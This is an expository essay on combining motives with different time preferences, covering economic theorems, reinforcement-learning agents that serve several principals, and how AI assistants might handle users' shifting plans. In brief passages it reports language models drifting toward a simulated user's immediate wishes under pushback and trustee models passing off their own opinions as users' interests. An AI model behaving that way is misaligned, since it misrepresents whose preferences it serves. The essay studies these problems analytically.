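Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value during Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued each delayed payment. Activity in the same reward areas rose and fell with that value, even when the payment was months away. This offers a simpler explanation of the earlier result. People usually value a payment more when it is immediate, so an area that tracks value will respond more strongly to it, even if the brain has no separate system for immediate rewards.

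In a study of dieters that Jackson and Yariv also cite, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) found that activity in one brain area tracked how much people wanted a food. This activity reflected both health and taste in dieters with good self-control, but mainly taste in the others. This result, too, looks more like one valuation that gives health varying weight than a contest between two selves.

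A single signal for value in the brain is compatible with several inner motives, because a weighted sum of motives is itself a single value. But Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies only if each motive has its own ranking of whole consumption streams, with its own constant discount rate. None of these studies measured such a ranking for any part of the brain. An area that responds strongly to money today may be only one input to the whole person's ranking.

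## Combining objectives with different discount factors in artificial agents

Engineers can build an artificial agent with separate motives, each with a constant discount factor, though nobody has shown that a brain contains such motives. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

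Standard models make the Markov assumption that the reward depends only on the current state and action. With a single discount factor, some policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal, so the agent needs no memory. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives an example that breaks the assumption. If someone wants dessert only after the main course, the reward for serving dessert depends on what the person has already eaten.

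According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, whereas engineers often treat it as a setting that keeps total reward finite and learning stable. If an engineer chose two different factors only for those purposes, replacing them with one overrides nobody's wishes. The difficulty arises when the factors express what somebody wants.

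### An agent that always plays

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent with two objectives, work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 under the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 under the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. There is only one state, so nothing the agent does today affects what it can do tomorrow. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

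| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work tomorrow 0.27, and work's relative advantage grows each day after that. But if the agent makes a new plan tomorrow with the same weights, it compares 0.5 with 0.3 again and chooses play. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

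Foresight alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given. Today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options, so play still scores higher than work today, 0.5 to 0.3.

### Why the discount factors would have to be equal

Pitis asks whether a better way of combining the objectives could prevent this, and proves that none can if it has to meet four conditions:

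- Each objective, and the aggregate, ranks uncertain futures by expected utility.
- Each is dynamically consistent. If two policies start with the same action, their ranking before the action matches the ranking of what remains after it.
- The aggregate is indifferent whenever all the objectives are, which is Harsanyi's condition of Pareto indifference.
- The rule works for any set of objectives, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

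The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Take two policies that start with the same action, and let $d_i$ be the difference between them under objective $i$, measured from the next step onwards. The Bellman equation, which is the basic equation of reinforcement learning, says that the value of a policy is today's reward plus the discount factor times the value of what follows. Today's reward is the same for both policies, so today's difference under objective $i$ is $\delta_i d_i$. By Harsanyi's theorem the aggregate is a weighted sum, and today's difference under the aggregate is

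$$w_1\delta_1 d_1 + w_2\delta_2 d_2.$$

The aggregate is dynamically consistent too, so it has a Bellman equation with a discount factor $\delta$ of its own. Applying that equation first and the weighted sum second gives

$$\delta\,(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2).$$

The two expressions must be equal for every such pair of policies. If the policies differ only under the first objective, $d_2$ is zero and $\delta$ must equal $\delta_1$; likewise, $\delta$ must equal $\delta_2$ if they differ only under the second. The objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that the rule work for any set of objectives.

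This proof is much shorter than Jackson and Yariv's because it relies mostly on the assumptions about gambles. The conclusion has no dictator, since the last condition gives every objective a nonzero weight, which may be negative. Pitis chose Pareto indifference over the stronger Pareto principle so that an aggregate could go against the wishes of a sociopath, but the impossibility still holds.

Pitis also applies the result to agents that, like language models, choose actions at random but give better actions a higher probability. Pitis describes this extension as practical, not as a claim about how such agents ought to choose.

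The second calculation uses the same weights tomorrow as today. Pitis traces this to the assumption that preferences about the future do not depend on the past, which is built into the usual way of comparing futures that start in different states. So although Pitis calls the second condition dynamic consistency, the impossibility result also depends on a form of time invariance, as Jackson and Yariv's does.

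### One extra number for each objective

If tomorrow's weights can differ from today's, the two calculations agree whenever

$$\delta\, w_i' = w_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $w_i'$ is the new weight. Each weight is multiplied by its objective's discount factor, apart from a common scale. This is Millner and Heal's rule. Pitis cites neither their work nor Jackson and Yariv's, and seems to have found it independently.

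In the example, the weights on play and work both start at 1 and fall to 0.5 and 0.9 after a day. Play is then worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and work is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so the agent starts work as planned.

An agent could follow the rule by storing its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis's agent instead stores one number $y_i$ for each objective. Each number starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by $\delta_i/\delta$ at every step. If these numbers count as part of the state, the reward again depends only on the current state and action.

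With constant discount factors, the agent only needs to track how much time has passed. Pitis explains the solution as keeping track of past play, so that the agent does not reward itself for playing again, but that isn't quite what the rule does. An agent that worked on the first day would have the same weights on the second, 0.5 and 0.9, and would go on working without ever having played. The person who wants dessert after the main course, however, does need a record of events.

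Pitis's version goes beyond Millner and Heal's by letting a discount factor depend on the state and action. If the agent discounted future play more heavily after playing than after working, the weights would depend on what it had done, not just on how much time had passed.

### Giving later steps a say

Under this rule, the first step's preferences control all later steps, which Pitis considers a strong argument against using it over long horizons. An alternative is to choose the fixed policy with the best average value over time, which in the example means working every day for a value of 3.00. Pitis objects that playing on the first day would raise the value to 3.20 and hurt no one. It wouldn't hurt successive decision-makers who care only about what is still to come, but a day of play lowers the work objective's value by 0.3.

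Pitis proposes two compromises. In the first, the agent commits itself for $N$ steps and then resets every $y_i$ to 1. The procrastinator then plays once every $N$ days. Judged on the first day, this is worth 3.04 if $N$ is 10 and 3.19 if $N$ is 30. The first decision-maker loses little because, after discounting, most of what it cares about happens before the first reset.

The second compromise, historical discounting, avoids abrupt resets by mixing the old weights with fresh ones at every step:

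$$y_i' = \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\delta_i}{\delta} + (1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{now}}.$$

Here $w_i^{\text{now}}$ is the weight that the current decision-maker would choose if starting afresh, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent keeps the original plan forever if $\eta$ is 1 and uses fresh weights at every step if $\eta$ is 0.

Pitis tests this on an agent whose preferences actually change. Over the first ten steps, the agent shifts from the original play objective to one that rewards play only if it has not played in the previous nine steps. The last column shows the value of the result under the agent's preferences at the first step.

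| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 0.9, the first decision-maker gets 97 per cent of what it could have had, and the agent still adapts to the new preferences. At 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, but the agent works for 50 steps even though its preferences finished changing at the tenth. A high $\eta$ protects the plan from both temptation and a genuine change of mind, because the formula treats them the same way.

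### The aggregate's own discount factor

Pitis's theorem fixes the ratio between the new weights but not the aggregate's discount factor $\delta$. One option is to use the highest factor among the objectives, 0.9 in the example. Another is to rescale the weights to add up to 1 at each step, as Millner and Heal do, in which case the aggregate factor would start at 0.7 and rise towards 0.9. Pitis calls the choice a normative question, leaves it open, and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

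If the agent follows the changing weights, $\delta$ doesn't affect its decisions, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change what the agent does. Under historical discounting, however, $\delta$ determines how much the past counts in the mixture, because the old weights carry the factor $1/\delta$ and the fresh ones do not. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.65 in the original example, where preferences stay the same. The agent then plays for three days and works forever after if $\delta$ is 0.9, but never stops playing if $\delta$ is 1. Anyone who wants to use historical discounting therefore has to decide how to choose $\delta$, a question Pitis leaves open.

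Pitis also asks whether everyone's discount factor should be replaced by an objectively correct one, such as the factor of 1 that Sidgwick's argument supports.

### Several principals and one agent

Pitis's objectives can belong to one person or to several. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study one agent that serves several people, whom they call principals. Each principal has a reward function and a constant discount factor. The agent maximises the sum of their discounted rewards as judged at the start.

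In their main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Renovating it would cost each of them $1 million in the year of the work and raise their earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The discounted totals, in millions of dollars, are:

| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
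| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would. The total is highest if they wait two years. The hotel is in the same state in each of those years, so an agent whose choices depend only on the current state cannot carry out this plan. If it renovates with a probability of one quarter each year, the expected total is 13.67, which is a little better than never renovating.

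An agent that added up the totals from scratch each year would never renovate, because waiting two more years would always look best. Pitis's agent procrastinates in the same way. Under Millner and Heal's rule, Alice would have 80 per cent of the weight after two years. Renovating would then be worth 9.2 and waiting another year 9.0, so the agent would keep to the plan.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always achieve the highest possible sum by choosing its actions based on the current state and the number of steps so far, without randomising. Their algorithm first finds the best long-run policy for the most patient principal, using the other principals' preferences only to break ties. It then calculates how much each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from this policy at a given step. A departure after $j$ steps changes principal $i$'s total by $\delta_i^j$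 times as much as the same departure at the start would, so the most patient principal's losses eventually outweigh everyone else's gains. From that step on, the agent follows the long-run policy, and the algorithm works backwards to find the best earlier actions.

This makes the patient self's takeover more complete than Millner and Heal's formula suggests, since no weight in that formula ever reaches zero. When an agent has only finitely many states and actions, a small enough weight can change a decision only by breaking a tie. Bob always keeps some weight, but from a certain year on, the agent acts as if Alice were a dictator.

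The computation is usually manageable. If the discount factors are far enough apart, the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If they are very close, the most patient principal takes a long time to prevail. Bahmani and colleagues construct a case with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524 in which the agent must look ahead about 760 steps, and a similar one with even closer factors that requires about 120,000. Doing without a counter lowers the total and makes the computation harder. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, even for two principals with identical rewards, so no efficient general method is known.

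Part of this was known long before. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) studies an agent that maximises a sum of rewards with different discount factors. It gives an algorithm and shows that policies without memory may not be optimal, even if they randomise, and that finite problems have an optimal policy that stops depending on the date after a certain time. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz explain that adding a clock to the state turns the problem into a standard one with a single discount factor. Bahmani and colleagues mainly add bounds on how hard the computation is.

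### A test on video games

The same inconsistency arises when engineers deliberately give an agent hyperbolic discounting. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues approximated a hyperbola by having an agent learn the value of each action at many exponential discount factors and take a weighted average, with the same weights at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, call this "theoretically incoherent", because an agent that starts afresh at each step may not be pursuing any single goal. They instead change the weights over time, again using Millner and Heal's rule.

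Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari video games, training each agent three times per game. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that could see how much time had passed, so access to that information does not fully explain the gain.

But some of the improvement from changing weights may come from patience, since they make an agent more patient as a game goes on, and a point in an Atari game is worth the same whenever the player scores it. The experiment is good evidence that fixed weights can hurt performance in practice. It cannot show that the first step's preferences ought to govern later ones, because nobody in the game has later preferences that the agent might be neglecting.

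*Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on controlling systems that affect many people, lists differences in time preference among its open challenges. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that the main methods for agents with several objectives can each handle effects on one timescale, but that a single problem may involve several. An example, not taken from either paper, is a person who minds both a bad hour and a bad year.

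### When the principals disagree about facts

Weights can also shift because principals have different beliefs, even if they are equally patient. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10 per cent sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse.

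If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, had already proved that no fixed weights can produce this policy. The robot always gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds.

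Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if the agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, and splitting it is worth 20. The formula is Bayes's rule, as in the example of the blackbird and its raspberries, but here it changes both what the agent expects and whose interests it serves.

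Everyone can foresee how discount factors will shift the weights, so Constantine knows from the start that Patience will take over. Alice and Bob, however, each expect their own weight to grow, and they cannot both be right. Like the two groups of citizens who support Mongin's first bridge, they agree because their predictions conflict. Pitis makes the related objection that an agent with better information than its principals should try to bring their beliefs together instead of settling their bets. If the robot already knew that the cake would look red, the bet would just be a way of giving Alice the cake.

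The losing side may also regret the arrangement. Desai and colleagues tested an agent on a grid representing a frozen lake, with a separate goal for each principal. The first principal believed every move would succeed, and the second believed one move in five would slip. The agent set off towards the second principal's goal, but after eight moves without a slip it turned towards the first's. The second principal's estimate of its future reward then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues ran this check because a losing principal might be tempted to end the cooperation. Constantine is in the same position when the tenth period arrives.

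If the principals share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula returns. This may seem to contradict Pitis, but Critch and Russell put their weights on each principal's utility from the whole history. As with Ada's and Bertha's lifetime utilities, fixed weights of this kind amount to changing weights on what is still to come. If principals differ in both patience and beliefs, the two effects multiply. After $t$ steps, principal $i$'s weight on future rewards is proportional to

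$$w_i \times \delta_i^t \times (\text{the probability that } i\text{'s beliefs gave to the observations}).$$

A principal with a discount factor of 0.5 can keep its share against one with a factor of 0.8 only if it assigns, on average, 1.6 times as much probability as the other principal does to what the agent sees at each step.

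## An assistant that weighs the user's wishes afresh at each decision

An AI assistant that acts for one person over many months is much like a planner who advises Constantine and Patience. Suppose that at every decision, the assistant infers the user's patient and impatient preferences about everything still to come, combines the two by a fixed rule, and takes the action with the highest combined score. It does not consult its earlier plans.

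If the motives stay the same and the assistant infers them correctly, its procedure does not depend on the date, so the assistant is time-invariant. It also respects unanimity and gives weight to both motives, so by Jackson and Yariv's theorem its ranking cannot be stationary. Because the assistant is time-invariant but its ranking is not stationary, Halevy's result implies that it cannot be time-consistent, so it will sometimes overturn its own plans even if it makes no errors of inference or calculation.

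A better memory does not necessarily make an assistant time-consistent. It could store every conversation and still be time-invariant if it used the record only to estimate the user's motives more precisely. The agent that Bahmani and colleagues designed needed a different kind of memory, a count of the steps since the start.

### Two swaps that leave both motives worse off

Suppose the impatient motive has a discount factor of 0.5, the patient one has 0.8, and the two have equal weights. The user is due 10 units of utility at date 1. At date 0, a trader offers 14.7 at date 2 instead, and the assistant accepts. At date 1, the trader offers 9.6 immediately in exchange for the 14.7, and the assistant accepts again.

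| Date of decision | Option | Impatient motive | Patient motive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep 10 at date 1 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 13.00 |
| 0 | Swap for 14.7 at date 2 | 3.68 | 9.41 | 13.08 |
| 1 | Keep 14.7 at date 2 | 7.35 | 11.76 | 19.11 |
| 1 | Swap for 9.6 now | 9.60 | 9.60 | 19.20 |

Each swap raised the total, but the user now gets 9.6 on the date when they would have had 10, and the trader keeps the difference. Doing nothing would have been better for both motives.

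Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who in 1955 applied it to people whose preferences run in a circle. The assistant's preferences are orderly at each date, and the loss arises only because they change between dates.

With these discount factors, a round trip can lose at most about 5 per cent of a benefit due in one period, but the loss can be larger if the first swap takes place long in advance. At date 0, the assistant would exchange 10 at date 10 for 12.6 at date 11, because it discounts between such distant dates at almost the same rate as the patient motive. At date 10, it would exchange the 12.6 for an immediate 8.2, which is 18 per cent less than the original 10. The losses are smaller when the motives are more alike. With factors of 0.8 and 0.9, a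 round trip can lose at most 0.3 per cent of a benefit one period away and just under 6 per cent of a distant one. People seldom get such pairs of offers, but an assistant that handled someone's bookings and subscriptions might get them often.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose a test that would catch the loss in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They call an assistant's policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the user might have. They devised the test for users whose preferences change, but it also works for two motives that stay the same. The assistant fails because 9.6 is worse than 10 under both motives. If it had applied the test to the first swap, it would have refused, because that swap is worse under the impatient motive. Carroll and colleagues admit that the test can be too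 cautious. When the reward functions conflict, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes, so an assistant following the test might never help a habitual spender start saving.

Looking further ahead doesn't fix this problem either, because the assistant in the swap example already counts everything up to the last date. A longer horizon does help in one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, where a system that considers only the next step keeps showing users clickbait, while one that looks further ahead stops because it takes into account the trust that clickbait destroys. The assistant in the swap example makes a different mistake. At date 0 it misjudges its own later conduct and values the 14.7 as if the user were going to receive it.

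### Where the weights come from

The example assumes the assistant knows the motives and weights them equally. In practice it would have to infer the motives, and behaviour is a poor guide to them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take them away.

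In their model, an impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self decides the rest of the time. Suppose the forward-looking self enjoys five videos on average, gaining half a unit from each compared with the best other use of the time, and loses 1 unit on every further video. If impulse carries the user on to the next video half the time, an average session lasts six videos and is worth 1.5 units. If the platform raises that share to three-quarters, the average session lasts eight videos and is worth −0.5 units. Someone who foresees this will stop visiting altogether, just when users appear happier than ever in the platform's data.

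Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones. In the theorem's terms, this makes the patient self a dictator, so an assistant built on the same principle could be consistent. Some evaluations of language models also favor the patient self. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide that gives an assistant the highest score for clearly recommending the option with the better long-term outcome, and the lowest for enthusiastically recommending the immediately satisfying one. The guide scores single replies, and it stipulates that the long-term option is clearly better, which is often disputed.

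In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict people's votes on policies, either by copying their expressed preferences (a delegate) or by weighing their short- and long-term interests (a trustee). When the trustee gave more weight to the long term, its decisions moved closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but closer to the model's own default opinions on issues without clear agreement. An assistant that claims to speak for a user's patient motive may likewise attribute some of its own opinions to that motive.

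The weights can also shift during a conversation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. One language model defended the goal over ten rounds while another, playing the user, pushed back. The defender increasingly sided with the immediate preference, especially when the simulated user drew on invented personal experience. The test used only one model and no real users, but the result suggests that persistence can increase the weight a preference receives, which favors the present self because only the present self can push back.

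The wording of a prompt may also affect whether a model chooses sooner or later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how far a prompt can change these choices.

An assistant whose weights drift because of prompts and pressure is not time-invariant, so the theorem doesn't prove that it must break its plans. But if it adds up the motives' utilities, it is guaranteed to keep its plans only if the weights change according to Millner and Heal's rule, and this kind of drift would match that rule only by accident.

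### Three reasons for changing a plan

Someone who planned on Monday to exercise on Tuesday may ask the assistant on Tuesday morning to cancel. They may have learned something new, such as that they have a fever. Their values may have changed, so that they no longer care about getting fit. Or nothing may have changed except that the effort is now immediate. Only the third case is the time inconsistency that re-aggregation produces. The assistant should still respond to new information and changed values, even if that means abandoning Monday's plan.

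Two questions separate them in principle.

| Reason for cancelling | Would Monday's self have agreed to cancel in these circumstances? | Does the user still want next week's session? |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Yes | Perhaps |
| Changed values | No | No |
| Passage of time | No | Yes |

The second question works because someone who wants to cancel only because the effort is now close still judges next week's session the way they judged Tuesday's session on Monday, whereas someone whose values have changed judges it differently. The first question is harder to use because Monday's self can no longer answer it, and Tuesday's self may remember Monday's intentions in a way that justifies cancelling. The assistant could ask on Monday which circumstances should count as an excuse, but few people can list them all.

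Changes in a person's plans are limited evidence of time inconsistency, because the person may have learned something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that when options can be ordered so that a person's liking rises to a single peak and then falls, the choices rule out consistency only if the person always reverses an earlier preference between two options, so someone who reverses it nine times out of ten could still be consistent.

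Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this with an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. About half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only a fifth did when they could choose again on the day. Such a switch can be consistent even though it looks like temptation. Suppose that on one day in five a person has overeaten and finds the healthy snack better by 5 units, while on other days the unhealthy one is better by 1. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better by an average of 0.2 units, so the person chooses it. On the day, they will switch to the unhealthy one four times out of five.

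Estimates of present bias are just as fragile. In another of their examples, a worker plans to do half of a task in the first period but does only 45 per cent on average. Depending on the assumptions about the cost of effort and about what the worker learned and when, the same data imply a $\beta$ anywhere from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future. An assistant that observes only the time at which a user finishes a task faces a similar difficulty. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that estimates from such data rest on assumptions with little economic justification.

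*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a law article, suggests offering people a choice between binding themselves and keeping their options open. People who know they are prone to temptation should be willing to pay for commitment, and those who know they face uncertainty should be willing to pay for flexibility. The article concedes that people unaware of their situation will pay for neither. Many users are both tempted and uncertain, so turning down a commitment doesn't show that a user is free of temptation. Strack and Taubinsky find that adding data on who accepts commitments does not solve the identification problem.

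They do describe a method that can work, which is to measure choices against something whose value stays the same in the meantime, such as money far in the future. An assistant could ask a week ahead how much of next year's money the user would give up to skip a session, then ask again on the morning of the session. New information would raise the morning answer on some days and lower it on others, but the average should match the earlier answer. If the user offers £4 in advance and an average of £8 on the morning, new information alone cannot explain the gap. The user might still be misjudging in advance how tired they will be, rather than yielding to temptation. They would also have to tolerate a great many questions.

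### What tests of assistants leave out

Recent research has concentrated on the second reason, changed values. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes Socratic philosophical discussion but comes to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive, and never says so. To find out how often such changes occur, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each participant rated six preferences that a planned life event might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A new job or a move is therefore a good reason for an assistant to ask whether a plan still suits the user, rather than assume that it doesn't.

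They then tested 25 leading models on simulated users with six months of conversation each. When the models answered wrongly about a changed preference, all 25 picked the outdated one more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8 per cent of all the questions correctly, though the researchers had kept only difficult ones. Two of the newest models did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change, which they had failed to infer, raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

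Other tests give similar results. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real dialogues, reports that models have difficulty with drifting preferences, and *PERMA* (2026) finds that even advanced memory systems struggle to keep a coherent picture of a user over time. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) observes that earlier tests rarely required a model to reconcile several revisions of the same information. According to *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), more recent tests check whether models retain information about the user, pick up unstated preferences and adapt as these change.

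An assistant could do well on all of these and still accept both swaps. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a user's preferences stay the same until a life event changes them, so no user plans to save and then wants to spend just because payday has come. A direct test would offer the two swaps in separate sessions to an assistant acting for a user whose motives and circumstances had not changed, and check whether the assistant ended up with 9.6. A control would include a real change between the sessions, to catch assistants that pass by never revising anything. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a deployed assistant.

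### Remedies for a savings plan and an exercise plan

The remedies are easiest to compare on two plans with the same numbers. Under the savings plan, the user gives up 10 units of enjoyment on payday and gets 15 a period later. Under the exercise plan, a session takes 10 units of effort that morning and brings 15 units of benefit a period later. If the user's two motives are weighted equally, each plan has an average value of 0.175 one period before it starts and −0.25 when it is due to start. An assistant that weighs the motives afresh at each decision therefore adopts both plans in advance and abandons them when they are due.

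| Remedy | The 10 due at date 1 | Savings plan | Exercise plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the starting weights, or change them by rule | Becomes 14.7 at date 2 | Kept | Kept unless the effort exceeds 10.27 |
| Plan around later re-aggregation | Stays at 10 | Never starts | Never starts |
| Require a period's notice to change course | Becomes 14.7 at date 2 | Kept | Kept, even with a fever |
| Show the conflict and ask | Depends on when it asks | Depends on when it asks | Depends on when it asks |
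| Follow the present request | Becomes 9.6 if the user requests both swaps | Broken | Cancelled |

A designer who fixes the weights at the start can easily build the faulty assistant by setting them at one half each and applying them every day to the utility still to come. The weights must apply to utility counted from the first day, which amounts to following Millner and Heal's rule. An assistant that does this can still respond to new information. If a sore leg raises the effort of exercising to 12, the assistant cancels the session, because the effort now exceeds the later benefit, which is worth 10.27 under the new weights.

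This consistency leaves the impatient motive worse off. At date 0, its discounting makes the original 10 worth 5 and the 14.7 that the user finally gets worth only 3.68. Fixed weights can also trap a user whose values change. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that served only his first preferences would persuade him to become a poet and keep him from quitting. Pitis proposes compromises, such as resetting the weights at intervals or mixing in fresh ones, which reduce this danger but bring back some of the inconsistency.

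Planning around its own later decisions would protect the assistant from the trader, because it would foresee swapping the 14.7 for 9.6 and so keep the 10. But this works only if the assistant expects the second offer. The assistant also gives up every plan that it predicts it would break, so the user neither saves nor exercises. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that people can seldom change their preferences much. But a designer can change an assistant's rule, so it would be odd to leave the fault in place and have the assistant plan around it, unless the later weights come from the user.

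A small extra incentive can sometimes lead such a planner to a much better outcome. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives an example in which slightly increasing one late reward multiplies what the planner achieves. Similarly, Constantine and Patience sold the asset at once for 10 units because they foresaw that they would not hold out for the last payment of 33.75. If that payment were 34.75, they would wait at every stage and collect it. An assistant could look for payments of this kind, such as an employer's pension contribution, before giving up on a plan.

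Limited commitment suits the savings plan well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a workplace scheme that starts moving part of a person's pay into a retirement fund after a month and requires a month's notice to leave. The notice period makes the user judge each payment a period ahead, when both motives together still favour saving. A user who is merely tempted on payday will therefore not give notice, while one whose values have changed will, and will stay in the old plan for only one more period. The delay hurts users with new information, such as a broken boiler, so the scheme needs an exception for emergencies. With exercise, the exception would apply too often for the commitment to have much effect, because the information that matters often arrives that same morning.

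Commitment also requires an assistant that can still act when the time comes. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies assistants' promises to do something after their turn ends, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." An assistant that cannot start a conversation or act later can't keep such a promise. A user who relies on the promise instead of setting an alarm is worse off than if the assistant had offered nothing.

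Showing the user the conflict and asking what to do takes some of their attention, and the result depends on when the assistant asks. On the morning of the session, the user already wants to cancel, so asking changes nothing unless it makes them reconsider. Asking at date 0 is more useful. The assistant could then tell the user that they would probably want to undo the first swap later, and ask whether to decline it or to accept it and hold them to it, either of which would avoid the loss.

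### The user's right to change course

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Alice explicitly asked for restraint, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, so the assistant did not have to infer her plan. Yet she is an adult, her new request is legal, and she may know something that the assistant doesn't.

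An assistant that is unsure why the user wants to cancel has strong reason to grant the request, even by the first day's standards. In the exercise plan, if only time has passed, cancelling loses the 0.175 units that the session was worth in advance. But if the user is ill and the effort has doubled to 20, going ahead loses 6.3 units by the same measure. The assistant should therefore hold the user to the plan only if it is at least 97 per cent sure that only time has passed, or 80 per cent sure by the patient motive's valuation alone. A cancellation reveals little about its cause, so an assistant will seldom be that sure on a single morning.

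The calculation is weaker when the user cancels repeatedly. Somebody who cancels every session loses the benefit of the whole plan, and a fever becomes a less likely explanation each time. The encyclopedia entry reports an argument by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman that many goals require no particular action on any particular occasion, so a rational person need not follow a fixed plan as long as they act often enough overall. An assistant could therefore let the user skip today's session without comment and keep count of the week's sessions.

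Always doing as the user says now would also limit the user, because any instruction to refuse later requests would lapse as soon as the user made one. Alice could never get the help she asked for. Running one's own life includes being free to change one's mind and free to bind oneself, and an assistant cannot fully respect both freedoms. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a compromise in which companies offer a mode aimed at long-term well-being that users can opt into. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it. Under this arrangement, Alice's assistant could remind her of her earlier request and then order the food.

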